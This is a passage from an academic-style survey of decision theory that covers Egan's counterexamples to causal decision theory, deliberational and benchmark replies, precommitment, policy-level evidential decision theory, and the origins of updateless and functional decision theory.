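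Egan also uses stranger cases to show what he thinks CDT leaves out. Suppose an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs is pointless, since you already know it won't prevent the bite. Yet it can look like a good plan if you ignore the prophecy and consider only what poisoning the dogs would probably cause.

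Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's examples add nothing to the case against CDT, because anyone who still accepts CDT after considering Newcomb's problem has no reason to reject it because of the button example. This argument has some merit, since pressing the button is only a sign of psychopathy and doesn't cause it. But a two-boxer can argue that she gets $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box, and Paul has no such argument for pressing.

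### Updating on one's own inclination

Causal decision theorists have mostly replied that CDT, properly applied, doesn't recommend pressing. The value of +4.5 holds only while Paul doesn't expect to press. If people who leave the button alone are never psychopaths, then a 5% chance of being one implies that he gives himself only a 5.3% chance of pressing (0.05/0.95). Once he sees that pressing looks better, he should become more confident that he will press, and therefore that he is a psychopath.

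| Probability that Paul will press | Probability that he is a psychopath | CDT's value for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +10 |
| 5.3% | 5% | +4.5 |
| 9.6% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −42.25 |
| 100% | 95% | −94.5 |

In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, Arntzenius (2007) has the agent repeat these steps gradually, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation, until there is no reason to revise further. Paul ends up 9.1% confident that he is a psychopath and 9.6% confident that he will press, at which point the two acts are equally good. The 9.1% depends only on the payoffs, so he would also reach it from a different starting point.

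Arntzenius adds this requirement to CDT because he thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. If Paul simply decided to press, he would regret it as soon as he took his decision into account. But the resulting theory covers only what an agent should believe about her own acts when she finishes deliberating, not which act is rational. Arntzenius admits that this is odd.

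Joyce thinks CDT required this kind of deliberation all along. A blackjack player who can look at her face-down card for free shouldn't ask for another card before she has looked, even if the odds she can work out so far favour it. In the same way, Mary shouldn't act on her first calculation, because its result is free evidence about the lesion. If the result weren't evidence, she should shoot, because her situation would be like having a gun that misfires 20% of the time, which is a good bet with these payoffs.

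Mary's deliberation ends when she gives herself a 25% chance of having the lesion, because a 25% risk of losing 30 then balances a 75% chance of gaining 10. Joyce says that Mary may then shoot, refrain or toss a coin. Whether she shoots or refrains, she will regret her choice, since neither act is ratifiable, but she can't tell beforehand which regret would be justified. Schwarz similarly says that CDT leaves the agent in the button case undecided about what to do and unsure whether she is a psychopath.

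So CDT doesn't simply recommend pressing. But the intuition was that Paul shouldn't press, and on Joyce's view he may. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, illustrate the problem by supposing that nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who refrains lacks it. An agent who shoots with 25% probability then averages −7.5, while one who never shoots gets 0. They say she shoots 25% of the time however strong the correlation is. But 25% is her probability of having the lesion, and it matches her probability of shooting only when the correlation is almost perfect, as in their example.

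Joyce accepts that shooting is permissible even then. He argues that shooters almost always miss, but people who refrain almost always pass up an excellent chance to kill Alfred. He also distrusts the intuition against shooting, because refraining preserves the status quo and people tend to be overcautious about giving that up. To show this, he describes a version in which Alfred is about to murder ten innocent people. Every payoff drops by 10, to −10 for refraining, 0 for hitting and −40 for missing, so the choice is formally the same, but some people are less comfortable about refraining. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* likewise argues that attention to risk aversion may make the button less of a problem for CDT. Risk aversion might explain some of the reluctance to press, but Paul would also have strong grounds for expecting the button to kill him, which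 seems a good reason not to press it whatever his attitude to risk.

Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, denies that Egan's example refutes CDT, because Egan's verdict on the act and CDT's rest on inconsistent descriptions of the situation. Cantwell still thinks the example reveals a real problem, because CDT can recommend acts that look worse once the agent has decided on them.

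### Wedgwood's benchmark theory

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, wants a theory on which an agent should leave the button alone but still take both boxes. The title refers to Tolkien's wizard, who says that we can't choose the times we live in, only what to do with them. Wedgwood takes this to mean that an agent should ignore whether her act is a sign that she is in a pleasant situation or a nasty one, and consider only how her options compare within each situation she might be in.

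For each state of the world, the agent averages the values of her options to get a benchmark. She scores each option by how far it is above or below the benchmark in that state, and then weights the scores by the probabilities of the states given that she chooses the option, as in EDT:

Score of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × (value of *a* in *s* − benchmark in *s*)

With the payoffs above, the benchmark is −50 if Paul is a psychopath and +5 if he isn't.

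| | Score if a psychopath | Score if not | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −50 | +5 | 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 5 = −47.25 |
| Don't press | +50 | −5 | 0 × 50 + 1 × (−5) = −5 |

Paul does not press the button. In the smoking case, smoking scores +500 and refraining scores −500 in every state, so the agent smokes whatever the probabilities are. For the same reason, she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

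But suppose a reliable predictor has put $100 in the left box and $120 in the right if she predicted left, and $1,000 in the left and $500 in the right if she predicted right. The rule chooses left, because left probably pays only $20 less than the best available option, while right probably pays $500 less. An agent who follows the rule will most likely get $100, while people who choose right get $500. Wedgwood finds this acceptable but reports that many of the philosophers he asked do not.

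The benchmark becomes a problem when there are more than two options, because the agent could always do something dreadful, such as giving all her money to a politician she despises. Including such options lowers the benchmark and can reverse the ranking of the sensible options. Wedgwood suggests leaving out any option that the agent is virtually certain not to choose, and any that another option dominates.

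Even then, the theory violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing an option shouldn't change how the remaining ones rank. In Wedgwood's example there are three boxes. In one state, box B holds $2,000 and the others are empty. In the other, A holds $900, C holds $1,800 and B is empty. Choosing A or B makes the second state 90% likely, and choosing C makes the first 90% likely. If only A and B are available, A scores 305 and B scores −305, so the agent takes A. If only B and C are available, B scores −710 and C scores −810, so she takes B. With all three, she first discards A, because C is never worse and sometimes better, and then takes B. So removing box C, which she wasn't going to choose, changes her choice from B to A. Wedgwood replies that having C available makes it a different situation, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking. This is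 consistent, but hard to accept for readers who expect a ranking of two options to depend only on those two.

### EDT with adjusted probabilities

*Egan and Agents* keeps EDT's formula but sometimes changes the probabilities in it. The agent first tests whether EDT will mislead her. She picks a feature that she cares about and that her act is evidence of but doesn't affect. She supposes first that the feature is present, then that it is absent, and each time asks whether EDT would compare her options correctly.

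The paper applies this to an example from Huw Price, a version of the smoking lesion with chocolate and migraine in place of cigarettes and cancer. If Coco, who loves chocolate, is in the hidden state, EDT makes abstaining look better than it is. If he isn't, EDT makes eating look worse than it is. Either way, he knows in advance that the comparison will be wrong. Paul doesn't know this about his own choice, because EDT misjudges the danger only if he isn't a psychopath. If he is one, EDT is right that he will die if he presses and live if he doesn't.

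When EDT would mislead, the agent assigns the feature a made-up probability that is the same for every option. Coco then eats the chocolate whatever number he picks. The paper also applies the method to Paul, and for him the number matters. He would press if he used his original 5%, so the paper proposes averaging the probabilities conditional on each act. The average of 95% and 0% is 47.5%, which makes pressing worth −42.25 with the figures above. A cautious Paul could use 95%. He doesn't press in either case.

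This gives the popular answer in both cases, but it is less evidential than it looks. Once the probability is the same for every option, the calculation is the same as CDT's, except that a different number replaces the prior. The paper gives no exact rule for choosing that number. If only 15% of those who press were psychopaths, the average would be 7.5% and pressing would be worth +1.75, whereas EDT would value it at −6.5.

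### FDT and the murder lesion

Levinstein and Soares think FDT handles the button case fairly easily. On the reading they prefer, to be a psychopath is to be disposed to act in certain ways, so Paul's decision function determines both whether he presses the button and whether he is a psychopath. He reasons that if he pressed it he would be a psychopath, so he doesn't press it.

The murder lesion case is harder because its description is incomplete for an agent who follows FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defines FDT as a fixed function. Given the agent's probabilities, her utilities and her picture of what depends on what, only one output is possible, and a lesion can't change it. If the lesion affects whether she shoots, something besides FDT must help determine what she does. A causal decision theorist doesn't face this difficulty if she thinks of herself as setting the act directly.

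Levinstein and Soares fill in the details of the case in one of several possible ways. Everyone has one of two built-in programs. One sometimes makes people shoot automatically, the other sometimes makes them refrain automatically, and otherwise both follow FDT's recommendation. The lesion makes the first program more likely. FDT's recommendation then matters only when a person's program doesn't override it. On those occasions, the chance of the lesion is still 20% and shooting is worth +2, so FDT recommends shooting.

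Suppose, for example, that the programs override FDT 80% of the time, and that 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it have the shooting program. If FDT recommends shooting, 184 of the 200 people with the lesion and 224 of the 800 without it shoot, and the population's average payoff is −3.28. If FDT recommends refraining, the only people who shoot are those whose shooting program overrides FDT, 144 with the lesion and 64 without, and the average is −3.68. Recommending that everyone refrain would therefore make the population worse off, even though people who shoot still do worse on average than people who don't.

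That seems a good defence of FDT's advice in this version of the case, though it means rejecting Egan's verdict about Mary. It also weakens the verdict about Paul. Levinstein and Soares note that the same model could apply to the button, if psychopathy bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls what he does. Paul's 5% prior would then be the right figure whenever his reasoning was in control, and according to FDT, he should press.

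## Binding oneself in advance and choosing whole policies

So far the agent has chosen with the boxes or the cigarettes already in front of her. Someone who sees a choice coming can sometimes bind herself, fixing the choice in advance so that she will carry it out whatever she then prefers. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens, because he knew what he would want once he heard them. An agent who follows CDT would bind herself to take one box but not to give up smoking, even though CDT treats the two cases alike at the moment of choice.

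### Two offers

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, splits the problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has the information she will use for her forecast. During this stage the agent can still influence whether the million goes into box B, and Burgess advises committing to take only that box. After that, the agent can no longer influence what is in the box, and Burgess thinks the evidence supports taking both.

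In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) compares Newcomb's problem with a version of the smoking lesion about chewing gum and throat abscesses. A CDT agent who could make an unbreakable resolution would resolve to take one box but would see no reason to resolve to avoid gum. Yudkowsky and Soares present the argument as two offers. One binds the agent to take only box B and takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast. The other binds her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads.

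A CDT agent who turns down the first offer will take both boxes. The predictor will probably foresee this, so with the figures used so far, she can expect $11,000. If she accepts, she can expect $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the offer. A promise not to smoke leaves her chance of cancer at 50% and means giving up the pleasure of smoking. She values her prospects at 500,000 with the promise and 501,000 without it, so someone would have to pay her to accept.

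This is a problem for Gibbard and Harper's claim that the two cases have the same structure. Their claim treats a disposition to take both boxes as the counterpart of the lesion. But binding oneself to take one box replaces that disposition with another, which the predictor then detects, while binding oneself not to smoke doesn't remove the lesion. The two cases therefore match only if the agent can't change her disposition before the prediction.

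A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes, because she can explain the difference by timing. Binding herself before the forecast causes the million to be put in the box, but nothing she does afterwards can affect what is there. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, mentions a variant in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent would then have no use for either offer. So the two offers show that the cases differ, but not that an agent who never bound herself should take one box.

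Burgess thinks she shouldn't. His later paper *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* compares the problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million tonight if you sincerely intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. You keep the money whether or not you drink. The paper concludes that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

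Yudkowsky finds this division suspicious. The predictor foresees last-minute decisions just as accurately as early ones, so people who decide on one box at the last minute do as well as people who bound themselves to it. He argues that an agent shouldn't need to pay for the chance to decide early if the payoff doesn't depend on when she decides. A causal decision theorist will answer that binding oneself early causes the million to be in the box, whereas deciding late does not. Yudkowsky concedes that he hasn't yet justified comparing the two by their payoffs alone, and he doesn't press the objection further at that point.

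### What an EDT agent would say to the offers

An agent who follows EDT would be happy to be bound to taking one box, but she wouldn't pay for it, since she expects to take one box anyway. Her answer to the other offer depends on what accepting it would be evidence of. Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda is a cleaner example of this.

A researcher will randomly give you either chocolate or vanilla soda. Each soda gives people an unconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavor. After drinking, you choose chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

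Once you have drunk the soda, EDT values chocolate ice cream at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Now suppose you can bind yourself to a flavour before the researcher assigns the sodas. Your commitment can't be a sign of which soda you will get, so EDT values chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000. An EDT agent would bind herself to vanilla, and would pay up to $1,000 to do so, because she knows she would otherwise choose chocolate.

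She can explain her change of preference by saying that eating vanilla is bad news after the soda but no news before it. Yudkowsky replies that she gets the same payoff for eating vanilla no matter when she decides to do it. If we reject her explanation for that reason, he says, we must also reject the CDT agent's explanation that a decision causes different things at different times. This seems fair, but it will persuade only people who already think payoffs are what matter.

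Unlike the soda, the lesion may already be present when the agent receives the offer. Suppose for now that her answer to the offer is no evidence of whether she has it. Being bound to refrain is then worth 500,000, and being bound to smoke is worth 501,000. If she expects that she won't be able to tell what she desires later, she also expects to refrain. Under EDT she would therefore pay up to 1,000 to be bound to smoke, which would prevent her from following EDT later.

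### Judging an act by its plan

Binding oneself in advance usually means giving something up. Yudkowsky retells a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which the first player must decide whether to trust the second. If the first player trusts her and she honours the trust, the second player gets 3. She would get 4 by abusing it, so the first player foresees this and plays safe, which leaves the second player with 2. She would willingly give up 0.2 for a device that forced her to honour the trust, and would end up with 2.8. If she could resolve to honour it without the device, and the first player knew this, she would keep the full 3. McClennen calls such a person a resolute chooser.

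Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for something similar by changing what an agent compares when the time comes to act. Ordinarily she compares the act she planned with the other acts now open to her. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, states Gauthier's alternative condition. Suppose an agent expects an act to be worse, when she does it, than some other act. It is still rational for her to commit to it, and afterwards to consider only acts compatible with that commitment, provided that she expects her life to go better this way than if she had made no commitment.

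MacIntosh (2022) lists the principles behind this. Gauthier holds that the aim of rational choice is for one's life to go as well as possible, and that the right way to deliberate is whichever way achieves this. He also holds that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect doing it to be rational. He and Burgess disagree here. If it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, Gauthier has to say that drinking it is rational too. His condition gives that result, since a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither.

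The condition treats promises and threats differently. Someone who receives a favour because she promised to repay it is still better off after repaying than if she had never promised. But if someone threatens to wreck both cars unless another driver gives way, and he doesn't, carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier therefore says she should not carry it out.

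Parfit (2001) describes a case that an earlier version of Gauthier's view handled badly. One man repeatedly tries to enslave another by threatening to explode bombs. The second man makes himself into someone who ignores threats, reasonably expecting this disposition to protect him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On the earlier view, it was rational for the second man to act on his disposition and die. Gauthier later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if one has reason to believe that acquiring it has made one's life go better, and in this case it plainly hadn't.

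The revised condition is easier to accept because it lets an agent abandon a plan that has turned out badly. But it also makes the rule depend on the agent's history, since she must already have made a commitment. She then compares the result with having made no commitment, rather than with the best commitment she could have made.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham drops the requirement that the agent has committed herself to anything. He begins with a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, with the whole apple worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10.

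Suppose Eve thinks that her answer to one offer has no bearing on her answers to the others. Then accepting any single piece can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so it only gives her a bit more apple. Under both CDT and EDT, she should accept every piece, which leaves her with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

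Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's decision theory is fine and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham objects that this changes the subject, because Eve would do well if she could bind herself, but she can't. Their defense would be good if every decision rule led to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves, but Meacham constructs one that doesn't, which he calls cohesive decision theory.

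The agent considers policies that cover every decision problem she might face. She evaluates each policy using her initial beliefs P₀ and her initial utilities U₀, where *w* is a complete way the world might be:

Cohesive value of π = Σ P₀(*w* given π) × U₀(*w*)

She then performs the act that the best policy assigns to the problem she faces. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she could have. The theory has two versions, because "given" can be read evidentially or causally. Both take account of what the agent learns, since a policy can assign different acts to different evidence. What she learns determines which part of the policy applies, but she doesn't use it to re-rank the policies.

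Meacham's next case, taken from Reed Richter, extends Death in Damascus. The man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before jackals come to eat anyone still in the desert. With each step towards one city he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he turns back, and he keeps doing so for four hours. Someone choosing a whole policy at the start would pick a city and walk to it.

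A third example, from Arntzenius, is about betting on baseball. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, betting on the Red Sox gets her $2 instead of $1, and if she hears that she will lose, it loses her $1 instead of $2. So under EDT she always bets on the Red Sox, and on average she loses $7 over the ten games. An agent who chose her policy before hearing any predictions would always bet on the Yankees and gain $7 on average.

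Meacham is unsure which beliefs his theory should count as initial. The first beliefs an agent ever had seem an arbitrary choice, so he prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also offers a second version of the theory that uses her current utilities and her current estimate of what her initial beliefs might have been. In Satan's Apple, the theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. There is no best finite number of pieces, and for any piece she is offered, some good enough policy accepts it.

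He also describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, although she will probably drink once she is there. This seems to me the most serious of his examples, because the theory evaluates policies as if the agent will follow them, and she has good reason to think she won't. Meacham concludes only that the failures of standard decision theory count against it, and allows that it may still be the best theory overall.

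### Policies in place of acts

The evidential version of Meacham's theory is a form of EDT for policies. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 post, calls it "updateless" EDT and calls the ordinary rule "updateful". If *x* is what the agent has observed, the two rules are:

Act-level EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest V(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*o* | *x* and *a*) × U(*o*)

Policy-level EDT: choose the policy π with the highest V(π) = Σ P₀(*o* | π) × U(*o*), then do whatever π assigns to *x*

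Under the policy-level rule, the agent still chooses the option that would be the best news, but the news is now that she has a certain policy, and she imagines hearing it before she has observed anything. The two rules can lead to different choices when an observation reveals something that the policy made more or less likely.

Parfit's hitchhiker is the standard example. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent would pay. Being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

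Suppose the agent has reached the city. Under act-level EDT, paying is worth −1,000 and keeping the money is worth 0, so she keeps it. The driver will probably have foreseen this and driven away without her. For policy-level EDT the comparison is

V(pay on arrival) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

V(don't pay) = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

The agent therefore pays. Paying is the better policy as long as the driver is more than about 50.03% accurate.

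The transparent Newcomb problem works in much the same way, though many people react to it differently. Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An act-level EDT agent who sees the million prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and one who sees an empty box prefers $1,000 to nothing, so she takes both boxes either way. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, her four policies have these values:

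| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 |
| Take box B only | Take box B only | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Take both | Take box B only | 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 10,010 |

Policy-level EDT selects the top row, so the agent gives up $1,000 even though she can see the million dollars and is certain to get it. Meacham counts this among the counterintuitive results of his theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the choice is the same as paying the driver, which most people find reasonable, and they suspect that people react differently because of how the stories are told. People feel they owe money to a driver who saved their life, but they feel no such debt when choosing between boxes. That feeling may explain the reaction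 to the hitchhiker without justifying it, so the comparison could equally lead someone to doubt that paying the driver is rational on purely self-interested grounds.

They also point out that an act-level EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If she arranged before the forecast not to see what is in box B, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem and take one box, which is worth $979,000 more to her than looking and taking both. A policy-level agent doesn't need a blindfold, because she can choose a policy of acting the same way whatever she sees.

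### A letter about termites

In both of those cases policy-level EDT gives up $1,000 that act-level EDT would keep, but in XOR blackmail act-level EDT is the one that gives up $1,000. The name comes from "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two things is true. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and what the agent would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse.

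Suppose the letter arrives. If the agent pays, the house must be sound, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. Under act-level EDT, she should therefore pay.

Now consider the policies from before the letter. Let *t* be the probability of termites, and suppose that being the sort of person who would pay is no sign of having them. Then

V(pay if the letter comes) = −1,000,000*t* − 1,000 × (1 − *t*)

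V(refuse if the letter comes) = −1,000,000*t*

For any *t* below 1, policy-level EDT recommends refusing to pay, because the policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 whenever the house is sound and never prevents any damage. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the extra cost of paying at $1,000 whether or not there are termites, but a payer whose house has termites never gets the letter. Correcting this makes paying slightly less bad, but refusing is still better.

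It may help to count houses. Suppose 5% of houses have termites, and compare 1,000 owners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse.

| | Houses with termites | Letters received | Termite damage | Payments to the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | 50 | 950 | $50,000,000 | $950,000 |
| Owners who would refuse | 50 | 50 | $50,000,000 | $0 |

Among people who receive a letter, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has termites. Yet payers and refusers overall have the same number of infested houses. The correlation appears only among recipients because the predictor chose whom to write to.

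This is why the tickle defence doesn't help here, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. In the smoking case, an agent who knew her own desires well enough would learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking. But an agent who knows herself perfectly and still regards both acts as possible will learn from paying that the house is sound, since the letter guarantees it. CDT also refuses to pay, because paying has no effect on termites. So policy-level EDT agrees with CDT about the letter but disagrees about the driver and the transparent boxes.

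| | Act-level EDT | Value of that policy | Policy-level EDT | Value of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | −990,000 | Pay | −10,990 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Take both boxes | 11,000 | Take only box B if it is full | 990,010 |
| XOR blackmail, with *t* = 5% | Pay | −50,950 | Refuse | −50,000 |

The values in the table are all calculated from the earlier standpoint, so policy-level EDT predictably comes out ahead. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the act-level rule on this point. Committing is itself an act, so an act-level agent who can commit in advance will do so, and the alternatives will no longer be available to her later. According to the post, an agent who never had that chance has no reason to choose as though she were still in the earlier position. Which policy is best is a separate question from whether she should keep to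 it once it is costing her money.

### Choosing before any desire is felt

In the smoking case, policy-level EDT has the agent choose before she knows whether she will feel a desire to smoke. With the population used so far, she has a 50% chance of having the lesion and a 50% chance of feeling the desire. Everything then depends on one assumption:

**The independence proviso: the agent's choice of policy is no evidence about whether she has the lesion.**

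If it holds, her chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50% under every policy. Avoiding cancer therefore contributes 500,000 to the value of each policy, and they differ only in how much pleasure she can expect from smoking. "Smoke if the desire comes" gives her the 1,000 half the time, so it is worth 500,500, compared with 500,000 for "Never smoke".

The earlier figures gave smoking the same value whether or not the agent felt the desire, but perhaps only people who want a cigarette enjoy one. The story leaves this open, and the values of the other two policies depend on it.

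| Policy | If only people with the desire enjoy smoking | If everyone enjoys it equally |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke if the desire comes | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Never smoke | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Always smoke | 500,500 | 501,000 |
| Smoke only without the desire | 500,000 | 500,500 |

On either reading, "never smoke" isn't the best policy, although act-level EDT, ignoring the desire, strongly favoured refraining.

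Under the tickle defence, EDT also recommends smoking, but an agent who is only 99% sure of her desire still refrains. Policy-level EDT is much less sensitive to imperfect self-knowledge. If an agent will fail to notice her desire one time in a hundred, her expected gain from "smoke if the desire comes" falls from 500 to 495, so that policy is still better than "never smoke".

The proviso must hold almost exactly, though. If the lesion were more likely given that she chose "smoke if the desire comes" than given that she chose "never smoke", by more than 500/980,000 (about a twentieth of a percentage point), she would again choose to refrain. In Newcomb's Soda, the researcher guarantees independence by assigning the sodas at random after the agent has committed herself. The smoker has no such guarantee, since she may have had the lesion since birth and it may be influencing her choice of policy.

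## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a fixed function

Policy-level EDT rates each policy by the news it would bring, so the smoker still has to ask what her choice of policy reveals about her. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) instead treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks what else would be different if that function had returned something else. A predictor who had worked through the function would have made a different forecast, but whether the agent has a lesion would not change, so it doesn't matter to her whether her choice is a sign of one.

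### Where the theory came from

An early version appeared on the online forum LessWrong in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines an AI that can read its own source code, S, and must choose an output given an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. Dai suggests asking what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than another output. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine would then receive Y. So would any program that runs a different subroutine on X, if that subroutine always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S running inside it.

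People later called this updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent never explicitly revises its probabilities after receiving X. One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging. The agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. When the coin lands heads, the agent considers how the whole program runs, including the part for tails, even though paying now looks like a pure loss. If the predictor is accurate, an agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way, so UDT recommends paying.

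*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to keeping a secret. Alice has drawn a card, high or low, and wants Bob to think it is low. If she shows him the card whenever it is low, he can infer that a hidden card is high. To prevent that inference, she has to hide low cards too, which hurts her when she has drawn a low card but would have helped her if she had drawn a high one.

Dai's first version chose one output for the input that had arrived. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a revised version that chooses a complete mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, which is a policy:

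EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is one way the relevant programs might run, U(*E*) is its utility, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best mapping once and then looks up that mapping's output for whatever input it receives.

The revision matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its response to 1 can't tell which button is better, because that depends on the response to 2. An agent choosing a mapping can pick "left for 1, right for 2". According to *Embedded Agency*, however, UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might face.

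*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) identifies two ideas in UDT. One is policy selection, and the other is the use of logical counterfactuals, which means asking what would follow if the agent's algorithm had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein credit logical counterfactuals to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT in 2017 and revised the paper in 2018. FDT is mainly a theory of how to choose with logical counterfactuals.

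### Two calculators

Yudkowsky (2010) imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You know only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket worth $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But you shouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if both happen, because both calculators will show the same answer.

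This correlation remains even after you inspect both machines completely. If you knew the exact physical state from which each of two dice was about to roll, you would learn nothing more about one by seeing the other land. But you could know the state of every part of both calculators without having worked out the product, and then you could still learn what the one on Neptune will show by reading the one in Mongolia. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the result of the multiplication and draws arrows from it to both displays. He presents this as a way to represent our uncertainty about arithmetic, without claiming that a number acts on the machines.

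Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the displays and the multiplication subjunctive dependence. When two systems compute the same function, both depend on it, so both would differ if its output differed. The systems don't need a shared history, since humans and aliens who had never met could both build calculators. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what her calculator shows, her note also depends on the multiplication. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

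A predictor can depend on an agent's decision function in this way without being a duplicate of the agent. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Gauss, who saw at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 when his teacher told him to sum them. His shortcut gives the same result as adding the numbers one by one. Similarly, a predictor can leave out details that don't affect the decision, such as the color of the walls. If a predictor is sometimes wrong, like a calculator that sometimes malfunctions, the forecast still depends on the function, but less reliably.

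Suppose an agent plays a prisoners' dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT the agent defects, because her act has no effect on her twin's. Under FDT she reasons that one function determines both choices, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. But Soares and Fallenstein note that someone who could reprogram one of two identical agents after the copying should make it defect, because the change wouldn't affect the other copy.

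### One formula for three theories

Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories as versions of one formula. If the agent has observed *x*, the value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

The hooked arrow is a placeholder for "if I did *a*, then *o* would result". Each theory fills it differently:

EDT: P(*o* | *x* and act = *a*)

CDT: P(*o* | *x* and do(act = *a*))

FDT: P(*o* | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

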